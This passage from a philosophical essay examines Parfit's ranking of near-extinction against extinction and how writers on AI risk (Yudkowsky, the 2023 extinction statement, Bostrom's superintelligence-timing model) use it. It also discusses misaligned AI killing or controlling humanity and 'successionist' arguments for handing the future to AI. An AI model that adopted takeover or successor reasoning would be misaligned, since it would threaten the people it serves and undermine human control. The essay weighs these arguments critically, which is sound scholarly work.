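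The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, and if nothing we did could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy* and consider three arguments for it:

- Any decent civilization might in time converge on the best way to live. They reply that a permanent dictator could understand what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out.
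- There might be an upper limit on value that many good futures would nearly reach. But suffering seems to have no such limit, and then even a tiny chance of a vast hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, so that every future that missed it would be nearly worthless. They are agnostic about this, and point out that different groups could divide up the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly. The total could then fall anywhere between the extremes.

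They think people are at least as likely to permanently lock in some values, institutions or distributions of power this century as humanity is to die out. They would therefore replace maxipok with a broader concern for any event in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent.

A commenter on a summary of *Against Maxipok* objected that most ways of locking in a bad future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been. The commenter argued that these would already count as existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. That may well be true of the worst cases, but the objection does not apply to the world government, which would make the future 5 percent worse than it could have been.

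MacAskill and Assadi see themselves as continuing a development that began with the fear of nuclear winter. Philosophers and scientists first worried about extinction. Bostrom then widened the concern to any drastic loss of potential, and MacAskill and Assadi want to include losses that are not drastic. Parfit's comparison belongs to the first stage, where the only question is how many people survive a war.

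### The charge that survivors' catastrophes come to look small

Émile Torres objects to the whole tradition in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* The phrase comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he writes that even the worst disasters of the past are ripples when we consider humankind as a whole. Torres charges that people who reason like this will make light of any catastrophe as long as enough people survive to carry on.

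*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* grants that many of these criticisms are fair to Bostrom but denies that they apply to Ord, Greaves or MacAskill. Ord does dwell on the people who would starve, burn or fall ill. But he also writes that a catastrophe from which humanity recovered would be terrible for the generations near it, yet might look like one more dark age on a scale of thousands of years. This is a gentler way of making much the same point as Bostrom's "ripples".

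Defenders of Parfit can reply that he ranks the 99 percent war as far worse than peace. He writes only that it would be worse, but it would kill about sixty times as many people as the Second World War, and nothing in the passage plays this down. His claim that the difference between 99 percent death and extinction is greater does not imply that the difference between peace and 99 percent death is small. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about their own view. They say that it is purely comparative, and that they do not believe the good we can do in the near future is small in absolute terms.

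This reply answers the charge against Parfit's ranking. It works less well when people use the same reasoning to decide what to do, because setting a budget requires comparisons. If we expect 10²⁴ future beings, preventing the 4.7 billion deaths in outcome (2) is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by about one in 200 trillion. Someone who relied on that figure alone would have to let billions of people die to reduce the risk by an amount nobody could detect.

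Longtermists have their own reasons to fear a war with survivors. Such a war could lead to extinction later, and MacAskill lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to improve the course of the future. But these reasons concern what the deaths might lead to, whereas Torres objects that longtermists give the deaths themselves so little weight. To answer this objection, longtermists have to give people now alive a claim that stays equally strong however large the future may be. Ord's concern for the present could provide such a claim. So could the special obligations to living people that MacAskill says we should weigh against long-term consequences, though he does not say how much weight they should get.

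## How writers on AI risk use the comparison

Ord retells Parfit's comparison in *The Precipice*, where he also puts the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other cause. Bostrom quoted the passage in 2013, a year before he published *Superintelligence*. But many people who fear AI consider extinction far worse than other disasters without mentioning Parfit, and they may not have got the idea from him, since Schell and Sagan reached it without him.

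How much writers on AI need Parfit's reasons depends mostly on how likely they think disaster is. A writer who expects AI to kill everyone can argue from the deaths alone, but one who thinks the risk is small may need to appeal to the loss of humanity's future to explain why reducing it should come before other problems.

### AI extinction and nuclear war

The best-known ranking of this kind is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wants governments to prioritize preventing extinction from AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He writes that allied nuclear countries should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training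 runs.

Yudkowsky does not mention Parfit. Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone, whereas Yudkowsky treats nuclear war as the lesser disaster and AI as the one that kills everyone. Parfit might have accepted this change, since by 2015 he thought nuclear war would probably not end human history.

Yudkowsky can give priority to preventing extinction from AI without relying on Parfit's claim that the difference between 99 percent death and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent death. He needs only the premise that extinction would be worse than a nuclear war, which almost nobody denies, and estimates of probability, which Parfit's passage does not include.

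Suppose enforcing the ban raises the chance of a nuclear war by two percentage points, and the war would kill one billion of the world's eight billion people. The ban then causes 20 million deaths in expectation. Suppose it also cuts the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth.

| Risk of extinction from AI without the ban | Cut in that risk | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.1 points | 8 million |
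| 10 percent | 1 point | 80 million |
| 90 percent | 9 points | 720 million |

If we count only the people now alive, the ban is worthwhile in the second and third rows but not in the first. If we also count later generations, it becomes worthwhile in the first row. Suppose humanity could expect a vast future and would keep 99 percent of it after the nuclear war. Extinction would then be about 100 times as bad as the war, so it would be worth accepting up to 10 percentage points of nuclear risk to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points.

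The lost future makes a difference to the case for reducing AI risk when that risk is low, but Yudkowsky thinks it is very high. He writes that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. His appeal to policymakers is therefore about people who are already alive. He writes that policymakers must realize that if they carry on as usual, "their own kids are going to die too".

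A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* also thought the dispute was about probabilities. The commenter wrote that most people would agree Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged if the risk were about 1 percent, but everyone would want to ban the machines if it were 50 percent or more. That is roughly right for people who consider only those alive today. But someone who accepts Parfit's ranking and expects a long future may find such proposals worth considering even at 1 percent.

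The calculation assumes that the ban would work, that no safer policy would work as well, and that people would lose nothing by going without more advanced AI. Yudkowsky also accepts airstrikes on data centres that break the ban, but a ranking of outcomes does not show that such attacks are permissible.

### The 2023 statement

Two months after Yudkowsky's article, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

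A signatory can accept the word "alongside" without answering Parfit's question. They may think extinction would be a thousand times as bad as a nuclear war with survivors, or only slightly worse because it would kill more people. The two dangers could also deserve equal priority without being equally bad. If extinction from AI would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war but is only a tenth as likely, the two have the same expected badness.

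This vagueness probably helped the organizers collect signatures, since a longer argument would have given people more to disagree with. They wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. But the vagueness also led to a misunderstanding. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then explained on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought serious but no reason to panic.

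Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that countries had worked together to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needs the same level of effort. He was using that cooperation as a successful model, so his argument doesn't depend on which disaster would be worse.

### If everyone dies

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its main claim. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they propose a treaty under which countries would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom thinks they favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

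If the title is true, the case for a ban requires no view about future generations. A government that must choose between peace and extinction faces both of Parfit's steps at once, and the deaths of eight billion people are reason enough to choose peace. Even someone with a person-affecting view, on which people who never exist lose nothing, would agree.

Bostrom replies that everyone will die too if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and the rest of us will die within decades. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who would otherwise die.

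This is a good reply to someone who cares only about people now alive. But in Bostrom's sentence, "everyone dies" means that people die one after another while others are born, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's it means that everyone dies and nobody comes after them. Parfit thought the greater part of the loss was that nobody would come after them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he is examining only the interests of existing people, and he leaves those of later generations for another paper. In a preface to the forum version, he adds that this work might never get done.

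His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit on *x* would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

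These limits compare launching now with never launching, and Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Three rates determine how long:

- *m₀*, the yearly rate at which people die before the launch, which he sets at 1/40;
- *m₁*, the rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400;
- *r*, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

If people wait a little longer, some will die in the meantime, but everyone still alive will have a better chance of surviving the launch. The loss and the gain balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 32 percent if research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait nearly nine years before launching. If it starts at 95 percent, they should wait 21 years. In both cases they would accept about a one-in-three chance that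 everyone dies.

The death rate in this model is too high for the near future. If one person in 40 died each year, about 200 million people would die annually, more than three times the number implied by 170,000 a day. At the actual rate, fewer people would die during a short delay, so the risk would have to fall to about 12 percent, far below the model's one in three, before launching made sense. That figure would rise again as the people now alive grew older. Bostrom's broader conclusion that existing people should accept a substantial risk still holds after this correction.

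Bostrom also considers the case where safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to test. In that case, he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who value extra years less as their lives get longer should wait longer. People who are old or seriously ill should want an earlier launch, since they may not live to see a later one.

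Parfit appears in Bostrom's bibliography only for his 1997 paper *Equality and Priority*, about whether benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom uses the idea that they do to argue for moving faster on AI, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

### What the lost future adds

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The model would then treat a 32 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 32 percent of people, chosen at random. Some may prefer the chance of extinction because everyone runs the same risk and no survivor gains from another person's death. But it puts humanity's whole future at risk, while the certain deaths would leave nearly all of that future intact if the survivors recovered. Parfit's comparison concerns this difference,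 which disappears when we count only the interests of existing people.

We can roughly do the calculation that Bostrom postponed. If the future is vast, the main danger in waiting is that humanity might die out from some other cause, rather than that individuals will die. Suppose this danger is 20 percent per century, as in Thorstad's examples, and that a successful AI launch would end it. It would then be best to wait until the risk from AI falls to about 4 percent. If that risk starts at 50 percent, with the same 5 percent improvement each year, the wait would be about 48 years instead of nine. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 70 percent of the people now alive would have died by then.

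The two calculations therefore disagree because the interests of people now alive conflict with those of later generations. If the launch were delayed, most people now alive would lose their chance of a very long life, but later generations would be more likely to exist. Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die makes this conflict easy to miss, because if it is true, launching now is bad for both groups.

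The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he finds its focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasized the quadrillions who might live later. He thinks the stated limits of the analysis let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation while still encouraging people to follow it.

The first complaint is only partly fair. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, already lists the point that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die. He has changed how much attention he gives it. The second complaint is stronger. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but he also offers policymakers a slogan, which is easier to remember than the analysis's restriction to existing people.

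Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He doubts they would. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject the question, even if the risk were only 1 percent.

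Consent would answer the charge that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives, but not Parfit's argument, because future generations can't vote and a majority of the living might accept a gamble that is good for them and terrible for the future. Häggström says he cares about future generations, but in a 2016 book he worried that politicians might take Bostrom's argument from the number of future people literally. He seems to distrust both calculations as guides to policy, regardless of whose interests they count.

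### When AI systems outlast us

In Parfit's third outcome, everyone dies and nothing carries on human history. AI might instead kill everyone and then go on to build cities, prove theorems and settle other planets. This fourth outcome does not fit Parfit's list, and some later definitions of extinction would exclude it. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Parfit later spoke of "descendants or successors".

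Whether the fourth outcome is as bad as the third depends on the AI systems and on which of Parfit's two arguments we accept.

| The AI systems that remain | Argument from happiness | Argument from achievements |
|---|---|---|
| Not conscious, with no science or art | As bad as (3) | As bad as (3) |
| Not conscious, with great science and art | As bad as (3) | Disputed |
| Conscious and happy, with no science or art | Much of the future's value may remain | As bad as (3) |
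| Conscious and happy, with great science and art | Much of the future's value may remain | Much may remain |
| Conscious and miserable, with great science and art | Worse than (3) | Much may remain, if suffering is ignored |

In every row, the AI systems have also killed some eight billion people. The table concerns only what comes afterwards.

### Happiness without humans

A Classical Utilitarian values happiness regardless of what the happy being is made of. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological wonders in which nobody is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". A utilitarian would consider such a society worthless, however large or intelligent it became.

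If the systems are conscious, we can treat them like the other species that might replace us. Let *q* again be the share of the future's value that would remain after a 99 percent war, and *s* the share that the AI systems would achieve. Suppose the future is vast and *q* is 0.9. If *s* is at least 0.8, the step from the war to human extinction is no worse than the step from peace to the war. If *s* is above 0.9, a utilitarian should prefer a world of AI systems to one rebuilt by human survivors, and if *s* were above 1, even to peace.

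Nobody knows what *s* is. It combines the chance that the systems are conscious with how well their lives would go, and it is negative if they are more likely to suffer than to flourish. Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complicated and that a mind that does not share them would create almost nothing of worth. On this view, *s* is close to zero even if machines can be conscious, because a system that kills everyone to pursue some unrelated goal has no reason to fill the universe with happy minds. But such a system might create conscious minds as workers, and they could be happy or miserable whatever its goal.

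AI that is not conscious could also be worse for the long-term future than a plague or war that killed everyone. Afterwards, another species or aliens might take our place. AI systems that took control of the Earth and spread through space could prevent that, and whatever those successors would have achieved would be lost too.

### Achievements without humans

People who value science and art may have more reason than utilitarians to accept AI successors. Superintelligent systems might surpass anything people could do, which counts in their favor if the highest achievements matter most. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", as Häggström reports, and to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Such systems would also be well placed to finish the projects that Bennett did not want humanity to leave incomplete. AI trained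 on human writing would start with all of the old mathematics, which the survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to read.

It is less clear that a discovery has value if nobody understands it. Sidgwick introduced the ideal goods by describing a man who wants his mind to be in contact with the truth, but a system without consciousness may have no mind. Its theorems would then be like Knutzen's pattern of lights that nobody will ever see. Even if a proof is just as deep whoever finds it, it is hard to see why a universe with nobody in it would be better for containing more proofs.

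Parfit's third ideal good, progress towards a just world-wide community, seems the hardest for these successors to achieve, since their community would begin with the murder of everyone on Earth. Many human states began with conquest and later became more just, so progress would still be possible, but it would take a great deal of justice to make up for that beginning.

The argument from achievements also has an awkward consequence when nobody dies. Suppose AI systems take over all serious science and art while people live long and comfortable lives. If only human achievements count, what mattered most is lost in this peaceful future. If AI achievements count too, the argument gives us no strong reason to care whether people survive to enjoy them.

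### For and against successors

Some writers think we should welcome being replaced by AI. Häggström calls them "AI successionists", and makes clear that Bostrom is not one of them. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to them. A planned handover of this kind avoids the strongest objection to a takeover, which is that it would involve killing people.

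*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a more moderate challenge. It disputes the belief that extinction risk sets AI apart from ordinary policy questions such as housing, medicine or even war, and traces this belief to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. The possibility of AI successors supports such a challenge, because the value at stake in Bostrom's essay is that of the minds that could fill the galaxies, whether or not they are human. If AI would fill the galaxies with good lives anyway, human extinction would not prevent that value from being realized.

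The case for replacing humanity with AI systems is weak even on the total view. Mogensen asks whether humanity's continued existence is morally desirable, but to choose replacement one must also show that what follows would be better. If there is an even chance that the systems would be conscious, their lives in the case where they are conscious would have to contain more than twice the value of the future we gave up. The future we gave up could also include happy AI systems living alongside people, so it is not clear where the extra value would come from.

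Wrongly keeping control would also be easier to correct than wrongly handing it over to AI. If people keep control and later learn that AI can flourish, they can still create as much of it as they like. If they hand over the world to systems that turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake and correct it.

Others would reject replacement no matter how well the successors lived. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of beings who would not otherwise exist cannot make up for anything that living people lose. Frick values humanity for its own sake, as one might value a language, and a better language would not console people who love the one that died out. Neither objection depends on whether machines can be conscious, but both come from views that support Parfit's ranking much less than the total view does.

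### Survivors without control

AI could also take control without killing everyone. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He points out that existing people could therefore accept an even higher risk of misalignment than his figures imply.

Survivors matter much less to Parfit's comparison after an AI takeover than after a war. When a war ends, the survivors can rebuild. If one percent of people survived a takeover, the systems that defeated the other 99 percent would still be in charge, and the survivors could rebuild only what those systems allowed. They might live comfortably in a small reserve for a million years. But if most of the future's value depended on people being free to settle other planets or govern themselves, almost all of that value would be lost, and *q* would be close to zero. Killing the last one percent would then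 add little to the loss, so the first difference would be much greater than the second.
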